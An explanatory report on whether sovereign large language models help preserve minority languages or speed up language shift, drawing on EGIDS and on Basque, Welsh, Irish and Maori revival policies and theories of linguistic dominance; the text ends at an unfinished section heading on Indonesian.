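# Sovereign Language Models and Minority Languages: Preservation or Faster Shift?

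## What are language shift and sovereign language models?

In language shift, a community replaces its own language with another, usually over two or three generations. Large language models are the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A sovereign language model is one that a state, a region or a group of states builds or pays for to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Governments often justify these models partly as a way to protect their languages. Speakers of smaller languages may benefit, but a good model in the national language may also give them one more reason to stop using their own.

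### One family, three generations

Karnopp (2023), in *Language shift*, describes the usual course in three stages, following a model that the sociolinguist Joshua Fishman proposed in 1964. A community speaks only its own language, then both its own and a new one, then only the new one. For example, grandparents in a Central Javanese village might speak Javanese with everyone they know. Their son learns Indonesian, the national language, at school, then moves to a city and marries. He still speaks Javanese with his wife and parents, but he speaks Indonesian to his daughter because her teachers and future employers will. The daughter understands her grandmother's Javanese but answers in Indonesian. When she has children of her own, she will be able to teach them little Javanese. The family's language changes through what one generation chooses to speak to the next, without anyone forgetting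 a language.

The family is invented, but survey figures from Java show a similar pattern. In *Can a language with millions of speakers be endangered?*, Ravindranath and Cohn (2014) report a survey of about 200 university students by the anthropologist Nancy Smith-Hefner. Only 11% used Indonesian with their grandparents and 13% with their parents, yet 62% (72% of the women) planned to use it with their own children. The students may not follow through on those plans, and they are hardly typical of Java's population. In a study of children aged 9 to 11 in East Java, which Ravindranath and Cohn also cite, city children reported speaking Indonesian to everyone, while most village children spoke Javanese to everyone except their teachers. According to *The Javanese language at risk?*, everyday Javanese holds a stable place beside Indonesian in the East Java village of Paciran, and only the formal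 register is in danger.

Pramuniati, Mahriyuni and colleagues (2025), in *Language shift between generations*, questioned 40 parents in North Sumatra who came from regional-language backgrounds and were raising their children in Indonesian. The parents were content with how their children did at school and accepted the loss of the regional language in exchange. Since the researchers picked parents who had already made this choice, their answers explain the choice but cannot show how common it is. Pepinsky, Abtahian and Cohn (2024), in *Urbanization, ethnic diversity, and language shift in Indonesia*, analysed 2010 census records for more than two million people. They found that living in a city made little difference to language use where almost everyone belonged to one ethnic group. People in ethnically mixed areas, urban or rural, were more likely to speak Indonesian, so people seem to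 change languages when they need one in common with their neighbours.

Three generations is a rule of thumb for how long language shift takes. Karnopp mentions Dutch migrants in New Zealand who changed their main language within one generation, and the Amish in the United States, who have kept theirs far longer.

### Minority, endangered and low-resource languages

A minority language has less power or use than a dominant language in the same society, however many speakers it has. An endangered language is one that children are ceasing to learn. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech on which to train a model. These terms have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the web, with Icelandic, which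 has about 320,000 speakers and a large web presence.

Javanese is a low-resource language, and it is also a minority language because Indonesian dominates school, government and the media. Javanese families differ on whether it is endangered. Icelandic is the everyday language of a state, is supported by schools and publishers, and is in a weak position only compared with English.

Khanna and Li scored 7,613 languages separately on vitality (speakers and transmission) and on digital presence (web pages, Wikipedia articles, datasets and archives). Roughly 2,000 scored above the median on vitality and below it on digital presence. They call these "Invisible Giants", languages with millions of speakers that AI developers overlook. The label is too strong for most of them, because a language can score above the median on vitality with far fewer speakers. The 2009 edition of Ethnologue, a catalogue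 of the world's languages, listed only 389 with a million speakers or more. About 6% of the languages have the opposite profile, with more text online than their shrinking communities would suggest. A large corpus is poor evidence that a language is healthy, because the text can come from clergy, scholars, enthusiasts and digitised old books even when few children speak the language.

Khanna and Li also object to the term "low-resource" because it makes a shortage look natural when it resulted from institutions' choices about where to invest. The objection is historically fair, but the term is still useful for describing a shortage of training data, and this report uses it only in that sense.

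### When children stop learning the language

The standard measure of a language's condition is the Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale (EGIDS). Lewis and Simons (2010) built it in *Assessing Endangerment* by extending Fishman's eight-level scale. EGIDS has 13 levels, numbered from 0 to 10 with two of the numbers each split into two levels, and a higher number means a weaker language.

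| Level | Label | Who uses the language |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | International, National, Regional, Trade | People well beyond the home community, from worldwide use (0) down to local and regional work (3) |
| 4–5 | Educational, Written | All generations speak it; schools teach reading and writing in it (4), or part of the community writes it with little institutional support (5) |
| 6a | Vigorous | All generations speak it, and children learn it first |
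| 6b | Threatened | All generations speak it, but only some parents pass it on |
| 7 | Shifting | Parents speak it among themselves, and none pass it on |
| 8a | Moribund | Only grandparents still speak it actively |
| 8b | Nearly extinct | A few of the oldest, who seldom have anyone to speak it with |
| 9 | Dormant | Nobody fluently; a community keeps it as a symbol of identity |
| 10 | Extinct | Nobody, and no community identifies with it |

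The decisive change comes between levels 6a and 7, when parents and other carers stop passing the language to children as a language of daily life, and intergenerational transmission fails. According to Lewis and Simons, a language first loses domains, the settings such as work, school or dealings with the state in which people expect to use it. Parents then judge it less valuable to their children than another language, and it begins to lose speakers as well. At level 7 families can still reverse the damage at home, because most parents learned the language first and could start speaking it to their children. Some 25 years later those parents are grandparents, and the new parents do not speak the language well enough to pass it on.

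Parents can stop passing on a language within one generation, but recovery is much slower and may take three. Lewis and Simons add a mirrored scale for languages that are recovering. On this scale, a community returns to level 7 only when a second generation of children learns the language from parents who themselves learned it at home. Reaching level 6b takes a third generation.

EGIDS gives a whole language a single number, a weakness that the Javanese evidence shows. Ravindranath and Cohn suggest rating separate speech communities instead, since a city and a village a few hours apart can be at different levels. They add that researchers hesitate to rate any large language worse than 6a, so the scale may miss the early stages of shift in the languages with the most speakers.

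### How a language model is made

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. When it predicts wrongly, the training procedure slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside it. The model learns grammar, vocabulary and a good deal of factual knowledge this way. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, typically instructions paired with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of merely continuing the text.

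A language model learns a language only from text, so the amount of text available in that language matters. A large collection contains rare words and constructions thousands of times, while a small one contains them once or never. Some of what a model learns in one language carries over to others, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Web text is distributed very unevenly across languages. In *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a large open collection, the amount per language ranges from about a billion tokens to hundreds of billions, even within a small selection of European languages. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that English made up roughly 92–95% of the training data of the American models GPT-3 and Llama 3.

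Developers can also select for quality when a language has plenty of text. In one of the main sources for the Swiss model *Apertus* (2025), developers kept only the best tenth or third of the documents for the 20 languages with the most text. They sampled documents in all the other languages at random.

Pretraining is also the expensive part. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 models took 39.3 million hours of computing on high-end chips, which is beyond most countries. The alternative is to fine-tune somebody else's finished model. Jupiter-N, from the British company Locai Labs, is an American open model that Drayson retrained on eight chips, partly to add Welsh. The Welsh material consisted of about 37,500 examples from professional translations of laws and parliamentary debates, plus 20,000 English chat exchanges that another model had translated.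 Accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on an easy Welsh science test and from 56% to 61% on a broader test of knowledge. The easy test has only 50 questions, so the larger gain is nine more right answers. Still, a small team noticeably improved a model's Welsh at a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining, and many sovereign projects also fine-tune existing models.

### What makes a model sovereign

Chae and colleagues found no agreed definition of a sovereign language model in papers, policy reports and company statements, so they settled on three criteria. Domestic institutions develop the model, usually in line with a national AI agenda or with public money; it uses local data that reflect the country's languages and culture; and its backers present it as an alternative to the dominant, mostly English-centred models. A private company's model can meet these criteria, as can one built on Meta's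 Llama 3. The definition at the start of this section is narrower because it requires a public body to build or fund the model, but it also allows models built on existing ones.

The vocabulary of sovereign AI owes much to Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI. The company launched its sovereignty initiatives in February 2024, and Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes it as a main driver and beneficiary of the idea. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told governments that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that the language of cultural preservation can also serve to justify extracting data and labour from the communities concerned. The concern for language can be sincere despite the commercial interest, but that interest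 is a reason to check which languages a project covers before accepting its developers' description of it.

Any discussion of minority languages should distinguish four kinds of project. The simplest is a state model for the national language, such as Ukraine's. OECD's *National Large Language Model* (2026) states that the model is meant to make up for the weak coverage of Ukrainian in existing AI tools. The telecom operator Kyivstar is paying for it and will hand it to the state, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*.

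Other states add minority languages to the national one. In 2022 Spain allocated €1 billion over five years to a plan covering Spanish, Basque, Galician, Valencian and Catalan. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, interprets the plan as a bid for the Latin American market and perhaps an attempt to outdo independence-minded regional governments. Jupiter-N similarly adds Welsh to English, though a private firm built it.

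A regional project is run by or for a region with its own minority language, such as Catalonia or the Basque Country. The project focuses on that language, and the regional government often runs schools and broadcasters that can use the model. The fourth type is a community's own model. Unlike in the other three, the speakers themselves have control, deciding through an association or a broadcaster what to record, what to build and who may use it. Kayser-Bril reports that some Roma fear a model fluent in Romani could help the police eavesdrop on them.

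### Three levels of language, two hypotheses

Most of these societies have three levels of language, with English or another global language at the top, a national language in the middle and minority languages below. Indonesian, a national language, is short of text compared with English. *FineWeb2* (2025), another open collection of web text, holds about 60 billion words of Indonesian and 75 billion of Dutch, although Indonesian has many times more speakers. But Indonesian is in a stronger position than Javanese, because it is the language of the schools and of nearly all print and broadcast media. A government that funds an Indonesian model therefore defends Indonesian against English, but also gives it a new use that Javanese lacks. In some places the top two levels are the same language, as for Welsh speakers, whose national and global language is English.

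Under the preservation hypothesis, a model in a minority language keeps that language useful in new domains, so parents still think it worth passing on. Drayson makes this case for Welsh, presenting digital tools as infrastructure for the Welsh Government's target of a million speakers by 2050. The rival hypothesis is that models speed up the shift to a dominant language. Khanna and Li describe a loop in which a model works badly in a language, speakers stop using that language online, less new text appears, and the next model is worse. Young people conclude that they need the dominant language to earn a living. A state model could start the same loop in smaller languages if it works well in the national language but badly in them.

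Evidence for preservation would be a rise, or a slower fall than before, in the share of parents speaking the language to their children in communities that adopted a model, compared with similar communities without one. Evidence for faster shift would be a steeper fall in that share than the earlier trend, especially in families that rely on AI in the dominant language. Neither may happen, and school, work and marriage may affect language use more than chatbots do. Test scores, download counts and the volume of text online cannot show whether a language is being preserved, because all of them can rise while children stop learning it.

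Khanna and Li concede that they have no data following languages over time. Collecting it may take a long time, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and the children born since then are still very young. Until they grow up, researchers must rely on earlier signs, such as uptake (how much speakers use the tools) and which language young adults say they will speak to their children.

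## Which language policies have slowed or reversed shift?

Governments and campaigners were trying to slow language shift long before language models existed, and some of their programmes are old enough for the first pupils to have become parents. There are three kinds of this work, which is called language planning. Status planning changes a language's official standing, for example by giving citizens the right to use it when dealing with the tax office. Corpus planning changes the language itself, by fixing a spelling, choosing a standard variety or coining words for chemistry and company law. Acquisition planning produces new speakers, mostly through nurseries, schools and evening classes. The German linguist Heinz Kloss separated status from corpus planning in 1969, and the sociolinguist Robert Cooper added acquisition planning in 1989.

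These policies work mainly through institutions. A ministry can open a school or fund a television channel, but it can't dictate which language parents speak at home. Linguists disagree about how much such measures can achieve if parents keep speaking the dominant language to their children.

### Fishman's argument for starting at home

In *Reversing Language Shift*, Fishman (1991) argued that work on schools, media and government offices fails unless families pass the language on at home. His eight-stage scale, the basis of EGIDS, also set the order in which campaigners should work. They were supposed to secure stage 6, informal use by all ages at home and in the neighbourhood, before moving on to compulsory schooling (stage 4) or to higher education and national media (stage 1), as Romaine (2006) explains in *Planning for the Survival of Linguistic Diversity*. Fishman considered success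 in other settings "merely camouflaged failure" without home transmission, since only home transmission renews the supply of speakers.

Fishman's 1995 speech *Maintaining Languages* argues that schools alone are not enough to maintain a language. Children pick up a mother tongue as infants from the people closest to them, whereas schools teach from a syllabus and finish their work long before their pupils have children. Someone who learns a language at five and becomes a parent at thirty needs friends, places and things to talk about in that language for the 25 years in between. Most revivals don't supply these, because that would mean changing how people spend their free time, which Fishman thought only small and unusually committed groups manage. He still wanted schools, provided they stayed "on tap and not on top of a language".

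Romaine found it hard to name any movement that had followed this order of work. When Quebec began to legislate for French in the 1970s, more than 80% of its population already had it as a mother tongue, so home transmission was secure. Fishman revisited a dozen of his cases in 2001 and found no "dramatic successes". That fits his warning that revival is hard, but it gives little support to his remedy. His most encouraging example was Yiddish in New York, which had weakened among secular Jews but grown stronger among the ultra-Orthodox, who keep apart from the society around them in a way few communities would want to for the sake of a language.

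Other critics object to the "stable diglossia" that Fishman recommended, in which each language keeps its own functions and neither threatens the other. In practice this tends to confine the minority language to the home while courts and universities use the dominant one. Paul Black and Patrick McConvell, whom Romaine cites, argued that Aboriginal Australians may need their languages in government and community agencies to gain the influence to promote them elsewhere. Lewis and Simons's account of shift, in which a language loses domains first and parents' choices follow, gives the objection some support. Fishman replied that people abandon a language because those with prestige speak another one at home, so adding the weaker language to official forms does little to stop them.

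A third group would stop measuring success by home transmission. Romaine argues that a language can gain users and uses, in ceremonies, schools or expressions of identity, without becoming a family language again, and that communities may value this for its own sake. Matras, in *Can we safeguard minority languages?* (2026), goes further, proposing support for networks of users instead of protection for whole languages. He recalls that activists once lobbied European bodies for a standard form of Romani, but Romani speakers now write online in their own dialects and spellings without waiting for a standard. Manx enthusiasts can likewise form a network with a few people and a WhatsApp group.

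These are good reasons to value more than one outcome, but they don't refute Fishman's prediction. The WhatsApp group can flourish while nobody raises a child in Manx, and Romaine herself warns against expecting new uses to restore home transmission.

### Basque: most young people can speak it

Basque allows something close to a controlled comparison, because its speakers live under three administrations with different policies. The Basque Autonomous Community, three provinces of Spain, has done the most to support the language. Parents and teachers there set up Basque-medium schools, the *ikastolas*, during the Franco dictatorship. In 1968 the Basque language academy began to create a unified standard, *Euskara Batua*, which let speakers of different dialects share textbooks and later broadcasts. Basque became co-official with Spanish in the Community in 1979. From 1983 parents could choose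 between model A (teaching in Spanish, with Basque as a subject), model B (both languages) and model D (teaching in Basque, with Spanish as a subject). Navarre, also in Spain, gives Basque official status only in part of its territory, and France gives it none.

The Basque Government's *Significant data* allows a comparison of the three. The school figures are for 2023/24 and the others for 2021.

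| | Autonomous Community | Navarre | Northern Basque Country (France) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils taught mainly in Basque | 71% | 24.5% | 7% |
| People aged 16–24 who speak Basque | 74.5% | 28% | 21.5% |
| People aged 16 and over who speak it | 36.2% | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| People aged 16 and over who use it at least as much as Spanish or French | 22.0% | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| Street conversations in Basque | 15.7% | 5.9% | 4.9% |

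In the Autonomous Community, 25% of people aged 16 to 24 spoke Basque in 1991, according to the Basque magazine Argia, and the share tripled over the next thirty years. The three territories started from different positions and differ in more than their schools, but the pattern is hard to explain without the schools. Young people are much more likely than the average adult to speak Basque where most pupils study in it, and only slightly more likely in France.

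Use of Basque has grown much less than knowledge of it. Since 1989, observers have walked the same kinds of busy street and noted the language of the conversations they overhear, without questioning the speakers. In 2021 they covered 145 municipalities and more than 215,000 conversations. *Measurement of the street use of languages* (Altuna Zumeta, Iñarra Arregi and Basurto Arruti, 2022) reports that Basque accounted for 10.8% of street use across all the Basque territories in 1989, 13.7% in 2006 and 12.6% in 2021. In France, its share has been falling since 1997.

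Part of the gap exists because Basque speakers are a minority. About 30% of people over 16 in the whole Basque Country speak Basque, and one person who doesn't is usually enough to move a conversation into Spanish or French. If speakers were evenly spread and talked to people at random, both members of a pair would know Basque about 9% of the time (0.302 × 0.302), and all members of a group of three would know it less than 3% of the time. Actual use, at 12.6%, is higher than this rough estimate because speakers live near each other and choose each other's company.

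The rest of the gap has to do with ease and habit. "New speakers", whose first language was not Basque, make up 60.5% of Basque speakers under 30 in the Autonomous Community, and 44.3% of speakers aged 16 and over express themselves better in Spanish. The Basque Government found in 2019 that 22.7% of primary pupils in model D, where teaching is in Basque, always spoke the language at break time, compared with only 13% of secondary pupils. Altuna Zumeta and colleagues point out that organised activities for children are often in Basque, while teenagers' music, sport and social media mostly are not. Use of Basque evidently starts to fall during school, before the 25-year gap Fishman described between school and parenthood.

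People in the Basque Country use Basque less at home than with local government workers. According to *Use Basque as much as or more than Spanish among the population* (2023), a table from the Basque statistics office, Eustat, 27.4% use Basque at least as much as Spanish with local government workers, compared with 19.9% at home. A town hall can hire a bilingual clerk, but a household will mostly speak Spanish if one member speaks nothing else.

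But parents pass on Basque more often than his theory would suggest. Where both parents speak Basque, 94.9% of children aged 3 to 15 acquire it at home, and where only one does, 66.8% acquire it alongside another language. Among people aged 16 and over with one Basque-speaking parent, 46% received the language at home if that parent was the mother and 37% if it was the father. Mixed couples therefore seem more willing to pass Basque on than they used to be. These totals don't separate parents who learned Basque at school from those who grew up with it, so they can't prove that parents are passing on Basque they learned at school. But they make it likely, given how many of today's young parents are new speakers.

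### Welsh: a long decline levels off

About half the people of Wales spoke Welsh in 1901, but fewer than a fifth did by 1991. Local authorities had been opening Welsh-medium schools since 1947, and the Welsh-language television channel S4C began broadcasting in 1982. Welsh became a school subject throughout Wales during the 1990s. A 1993 act required public bodies to treat Welsh and English equally, and a 2011 law gave Welsh official status.

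The number of Welsh speakers has stopped collapsing but has not clearly recovered. Census counts rose from about 508,000 in 1991 to 582,000 in 2001, then fell. The Conversation reports a 2021 count of 538,300, just under 18% of the population. Much of the latest fall was among children, whose parents usually answer for them, so it may partly reflect how parents judged their children's Welsh after the pandemic closed schools.

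Daily use of Welsh is high compared with the other cases. The Journal's *FactFind*, a 2022 Irish comparison of European minority languages, reports that around 10% of adults aged 25 and over say they speak Welsh every day. The figure comes from face-to-face interviews, in which people tend to overstate their Welsh, but even a much lower figure would be well above the Irish one.

Welsh also had advantages that no recent policy created. Jeffrey Kallen, a retired linguist, told The Journal that Protestant preachers translated the Bible and gave ordinary people a reason to read Welsh. Ireland had no equivalent, and its elite had begun moving to English in the 16th century. These advantages make it hard to say how much S4C or the 1993 act contributed. Welsh also shows signs of the shift from home to institution that Fishman warned about. Research that Romaine cites found it gaining ground in administration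 and education while losing some of its dominance in the home and, in some areas, the chapel.

Expanding Welsh-medium schools also has drawbacks. The Conversation describes a shortage of teachers fluent in Welsh, and pupils from English-speaking homes who struggle in Welsh-medium classes. The schools also report lower grades overall. But people who leave school proficient in Welsh earn more on average in Wales, which gives parents a practical reason to choose these schools.

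### Irish: widely known, seldom spoken

Irish has had more state backing than any of the other languages and has the widest gap between knowledge and use. The new Irish state made it the national language in 1922 and soon required schools to teach it. The 1937 constitution made it the first official language. Until 1973, pupils who failed Irish could not receive their school-leaving certificate.

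In the 2016 census, almost 1.8 million people, 40% of the population, said they could speak Irish. The Journal reports that 980,000 of them never spoke it or spoke it only in school, and that 74,000, under 2% of the population, spoke it daily outside education. The 2022 census results were nearly the same, with 1.87 million speakers and about 72,000 daily speakers.

Fishman said in 1995 that over roughly 75 years of revival, the share of people with Irish as their mother tongue had fallen from 5% to 3%, while the share who understood it had risen to two-thirds. He described Irish visitors to Paris who spoke Irish in cafés so that nobody would think they were from England, then went back to speaking English in Dublin. Romaine summarises later research by Pádraig Ó Riagáin, which found that schools did more than Irish-speaking families to keep the number of bilinguals steady. Few pupils' parents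 speak Irish at home, so each class has to start almost from the beginning.

Ireland's experience is strong evidence against using compulsory lessons to change what people speak. It provides less evidence about immersion, since only about 6% of pupils there learn their other subjects through Irish, whereas 71% of pupils in the Basque Autonomous Community learn through Basque. Julian de Spáinn of Conradh na Gaeilge, the main organisation campaigning for Irish, told The Journal that the government was making a mistake by favouring Irish-language streams inside English-medium schools over full immersion.

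### Māori: grandparents in the nursery

By the 1970s most fluent Māori speakers were middle-aged or older, and very few children were learning the language at home. The first *kōhanga reo*, or language nest, opened in 1982. It was a preschool that families helped to run, where older speakers looked after small children entirely in Māori. This is acquisition planning, but it resembles a home more than a classroom. Children whose parents had never learned the language could learn it from people of their grandparents' generation. Fishman approved of such pairings, partly because grandchildren feel no guilt about having given the language up.

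Language nests spread quickly, and by the mid-1990s more than 800 of them served about 14,000 children. Māori-medium primary schools began opening in 1985, Māori became an official language in 1987, and a Māori television channel launched in 2004.

In the census, the share of Māori who could hold an everyday conversation in the language fell from about 25% in 2001 to 21% in 2013, as older native speakers died faster than new ones replaced them. In the population as a whole, the number of speakers then rose from about 186,000 in 2018 to 214,000 in 2023. The census records whether people can speak Māori, not how often they speak it, so it has no daily-use figure to compare with the Irish one. The linguist Bernard Spolsky proposed calling a rise in a language's status and visibility "regeneration" and the return of home transmission "revitalization." Māori has clearly had regeneration, but the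 evidence for revitalization is much weaker.

Richard Benton, who researched Māori for decades, thought the government was spending its money badly. According to Romaine, he objected to the official aim of using Māori for every modern activity. He argued that inventing a full scientific vocabulary would be expensive and might turn Māori into a word-for-word copy of English, and that the money could instead support the institutions where people already had reasons to speak it.

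### Why Hebrew is a poor model

Campaigners often cite Hebrew as proof that a dead language can be revived. Fishman knew of no other language that had gone from the written record to the everyday speech of a whole society. But Hebrew had never gone out of use in prayer, study and literature, so the early revivalists could already read it. The Jewish settlers who arrived in Palestine from the 1880s spoke many languages and needed one in common. Some were also deliberately breaking with the society they had come from and building new communities, where they could choose what to speak from the start.

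In Palestine, immigrants' need for a shared language helped Hebrew at the expense of Yiddish and the other languages they had brought. The same need works against most minority languages, because the language people share with their neighbours is usually the dominant one, as in the ethnically mixed parts of Indonesia.

### Do the headline figures hide decline?

The Irish sociolinguist Conchúr Ó Giollagáin thinks much current policy is a distraction. In an interview with the Basque journalist Arantxa Iraola (*Conchúr Ó Giollagáin*), he argues that governments fund education, media, technology and the arts because these are visible and easy to administer. They do far less to help people keep living and working in the districts where a minority language is still the language of the community. Language organisations depend on the same public money, so they have little reason to complain. He calls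 the result "toxic optimism".

By his count, only about 20,000 first-language speakers live fully in Irish in Ireland's strongholds, the Gaeltacht, while 1.7 million people claim some knowledge of the language. He expects the present generation there to be the last to live entirely in Irish. Iraola mentions a study according to which the Basque strongholds could almost disappear by 2036.

The street survey supports part of the criticism. Altuna Zumeta and colleagues found that use of Basque had fallen in the area where most people speak it and risen in areas where few do. An unchanged average for the whole country can therefore hide a loss in the places that matter most for passing the language on at home. A thousand speakers who make up a whole village can use their language with everyone they meet, but if they were spread through a city of 100,000, only about one neighbour in a hundred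 would understand them.

Defenders of current policy can reasonably argue that it has added speakers and that Irish would be weaker without efforts to revive it. Ó Giollagáin didn't deny Iraola's point that schools, media and technology had often increased the number of speakers. He said that all speakers deserve support but that the strongholds should come first. Altuna Zumeta and colleagues describe it as a great achievement that Basque is now more common on the street among children than among old people, the reverse of the usual pattern in minority languages. Kallen argues that Irish should be judged against expectations in the 1860s, when it looked likely to die within a generation or two. Fishman, though critical of relying on schools, also believed that Irish would be in a worse state without the revivalists.

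That last claim can't be tested, because nobody can rerun Irish history without the revival. The two sides disagree less about remedies than their rhetoric suggests. De Spáinn defends recent measures, such as a rule that 20% of new civil servants must be competent in Irish, and says they need years to take effect. He also told The Journal that the Gaeltacht has no future if young people can't afford to live there. The two sides still disagree about whether extra money should go, for example, to a new school in Dublin or to housing in Donegal. On the Basque evidence, Ó Giollagáin is right that strongholds need support of their own.

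### What software could supply

Software can help most easily with corpus planning. A model that writes good Basque can draft worksheets, subtitle films and correct an official's spelling at little cost, and the unified standard gives developers a consistent form of the language to train it on. But a shortage of words and texts was seldom the main obstacle. Romaine cites the linguist E. Annamalai on the millions of technical terms that Indian experts coined to prepare Indian languages to replace English. He thought they had the order wrong, because a language acquires such terms when people start using it for work that needs them.

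Software could also make status planning cheaper. A Welsh council that must answer letters in Welsh could reply faster if software drafted the replies and a fluent employee checked them. A law would still be needed to create the duty, and somebody would have to enforce it.

In acquisition planning, a chatbot for conversation practice might help with the shortage of Welsh-speaking teachers, or let English-speaking parents follow their children's homework. It might also help the many Basque speakers who find Spanish easier. Someone who learned the language in a classroom may know the word for photosynthesis but not what to say to a baby in the bath, and could ask a chatbot without embarrassment. This last use is closest to Fishman's concern because it could affect what a parent says at home. None of the four cases included a test of anything like it.

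Other speakers are much harder to supply. A Basque chatbot never forces its user to switch to Spanish, as a single Spanish-speaking friend does, but talking to it adds nothing to the conversations Basque speakers have with each other. Software can help scattered speakers find one another, as Matras describes for Manx. But it can't replace the older people who staffed the language nests or classmates who keep speaking Basque after class, and it doesn't provide affordable housing in the Gaeltacht.

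## When has promoting a national language weakened smaller ones?

In most countries, schools, broadcasters and public offices work in the national language, and governments have used these institutions to spread it, much as the Basque Government used its own institutions to spread Basque. Governments usually wanted a literate workforce and citizens who could understand each other, not to eliminate other languages, but smaller languages have often declined. Linguists disagree about how much of this decline national languages have caused, and much of their debate has been about English instead.

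### The case against English

In *Linguistic Imperialism* (1992), the British linguist Robert Phillipson asked why English kept its position in former British colonies. Colonial governments had run the courts, the civil service and the better schools in English, so the small elite that knew English took power at independence. Britain and the United States then paid for teachers, textbooks and advisers to keep English in place. Phillipson cited a 1956 British Cabinet report on teaching English overseas, which stayed secret for 30 years, as evidence that national political and economic interests came first. He denied that this amounted to a conspiracy.

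Phillipson drew five beliefs of the English-teaching profession from a 1961 Commonwealth conference at Makerere in Uganda: that teachers should use only English in class, that native speakers teach it best, that children should start early, that more English gives better results, and that using other languages lowers standards. He called all five fallacies. Acting on any of them gives English more lesson time, money and jobs.

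Finally, Phillipson used the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea of hegemony to explain why people in the former colonies accepted this. Gramsci argued that a ruling class keeps its position partly by getting everyone else to accept its view of the world as common sense. Parents come to see English as the obvious choice for their children, and their demand justifies the next round of spending. Phillipson used the term "linguistic imperialism" to describe how unequal institutions and resources keep one language dominant, with or without force.

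### Did people choose English for themselves?

In *Ironising the Myth of Linguicism*, the applied linguist Alan Davies reread the Makerere report and found it more cautious than Phillipson had suggested. The report recommended an early start in English only "when this is of advantage to the child", and more than a third of its proposed research topics concerned the learners' own languages and cultures. Davies objected most strongly to the concept of hegemony, because if everyone who wants English has been persuaded to want it against their own interests, no amount of demand for English can count against the theory.

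Davies had seen that demand for English in Nepal. The government banned English-medium schooling in the early 1970s, and until it lifted the ban in the 1980s, middle-class parents sent their children to English-medium schools across the Indian border in Darjeeling. Davies and two colleagues then surveyed English teaching in Nepal and found that no schoolteacher in their sample could read ordinary English adequately. They advised delaying English until well into secondary school. Officials refused because many poor children left after two or three years of primary school, and a late start would openly shut them out.

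Other critics also thought that Phillipson had left out the people who learned English. Janina Brutt-Griffler used colonial records to argue that Britain more often rationed English than imposed it. Administrators in Africa and Asia taught most pupils in local languages and reserved English for an elite, partly to control the working classes. Colonial subjects demanded English and used it against the empire. Suresh Canagarajah described Tamil students in Jaffna, Sri Lanka, who wanted English qualifications but filled the margins of their textbooks with comments and drawings from Tamil life.

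In *Myths and Realities of 'Global' English*, Phillipson (2017) replied that people do choose the dominant language because they expect it to serve them best, but that schools and employers limit what they can sensibly choose. At some Scandinavian universities, for example, academics earn more for an article in English than for one in the national language. He considered the spread of English harmless when people add it to the languages they already use, which gives them more "linguistic capital", and harmful when it replaces those languages and dispossesses them of that capital. He wrote that whether English is adding to or replacing other languages is an empirical question in each place.

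This answers the point about choice fairly well. The Nepalese parents acted sensibly in a country where somebody had arranged for English to lead to good jobs. Hegemony is still a poor explanation, since the theory fits whatever people choose. But researchers can check whether any dominant language is adding to other languages or replacing them.

### Which languages replace the small ones?

In *Colonization, Globalization, and the Future of Languages in the Twenty-First Century*, the linguist Salikoko Mufwene argues that English and other European languages replaced local ones mainly in settlement colonies, such as those in North America and Australia. Settlers there built an economy in their own language, and everyone else eventually had to work in it. In colonies that Europeans ruled mainly to extract goods, only a small elite needed the European language, and most people kept using their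 own.

Smaller languages in those countries have tended to lose speakers to a neighbour's language. Many African languages lost speakers to other African languages that offered a more reliable living. In Taiwan, where few people use English daily, the indigenous Formosan languages are giving way to Chinese, the language of local business. Malay has spread in Malaysia at the expense of several indigenous languages. Mufwene relies on examples here and doesn't count how many languages each kind of competing language has displaced. His exception is also large, because English is both the national and the global language in the United States and Australia.

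Phillipson accepts that Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Turkish also dominate other languages, and considers English the most widespread case. National languages such as Nepali and Indonesian can benefit from state funding, schooling and parents' common sense in the same way as English. Davies notes that Nepali, which the ban on English-medium schools was meant to strengthen, is itself a colonising language that arrived about 300 years ago.

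### Why people learn upwards

In *Words of the World* (2001), the Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan offered a simpler account of why some languages attract learners. He measured a language's usefulness for communication by its Q-value, the share of all people who speak it multiplied by the share of multilingual people who speak it. The second share matters because multilingual people can pass messages on to those who don't know the language.

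A hypothetical island has 100 people, three local languages called Hill, River and Coast, and a national language called National. Each local language has 20 speakers who know no other language and 10 who also speak National. The other 10 islanders speak only National.

| | Share of all 100 people | Share of the 30 bilinguals | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill (River and Coast are the same) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
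| National | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A woman who speaks only Hill is deciding whether to learn River or National. De Swaan would compare the Q-values of the two possible pairs of languages. With Hill and River she could talk to 60 people, including 20 of the 30 bilinguals, which gives 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40. With Hill and National she could also talk to 60 people, but these would include all 30 bilinguals, which gives 0.60 × 1.00 = 0.60, so she learns National. River and Coast speakers have the same reason to learn it, and each new learner makes National more useful to the next, so hardly anybody learns a neighbour's language. De Swaan thought the world's languages formed a similar hierarchy, with thousands of local languages at the bottom, national languages above them, then about a dozen international ones (including Malay and Swahili), and English at the top.

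If 10 more Hill speakers learn National, Hill's Q-value at first rises to 0.15, because half of the island's 40 bilinguals now speak Hill. It drops to 0.07 in the next generation if 10 of the Hill bilinguals are succeeded by children who speak only National. Once every Hill speaker also knows National, a child who speaks National gains no extra contacts by learning Hill. Parents then have no reason based on the Q-value to pass Hill on, although they may have other reasons, such as affection, religion or a grandmother who prefers it.

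### Indonesian: known by most, spoken at home by a fifth

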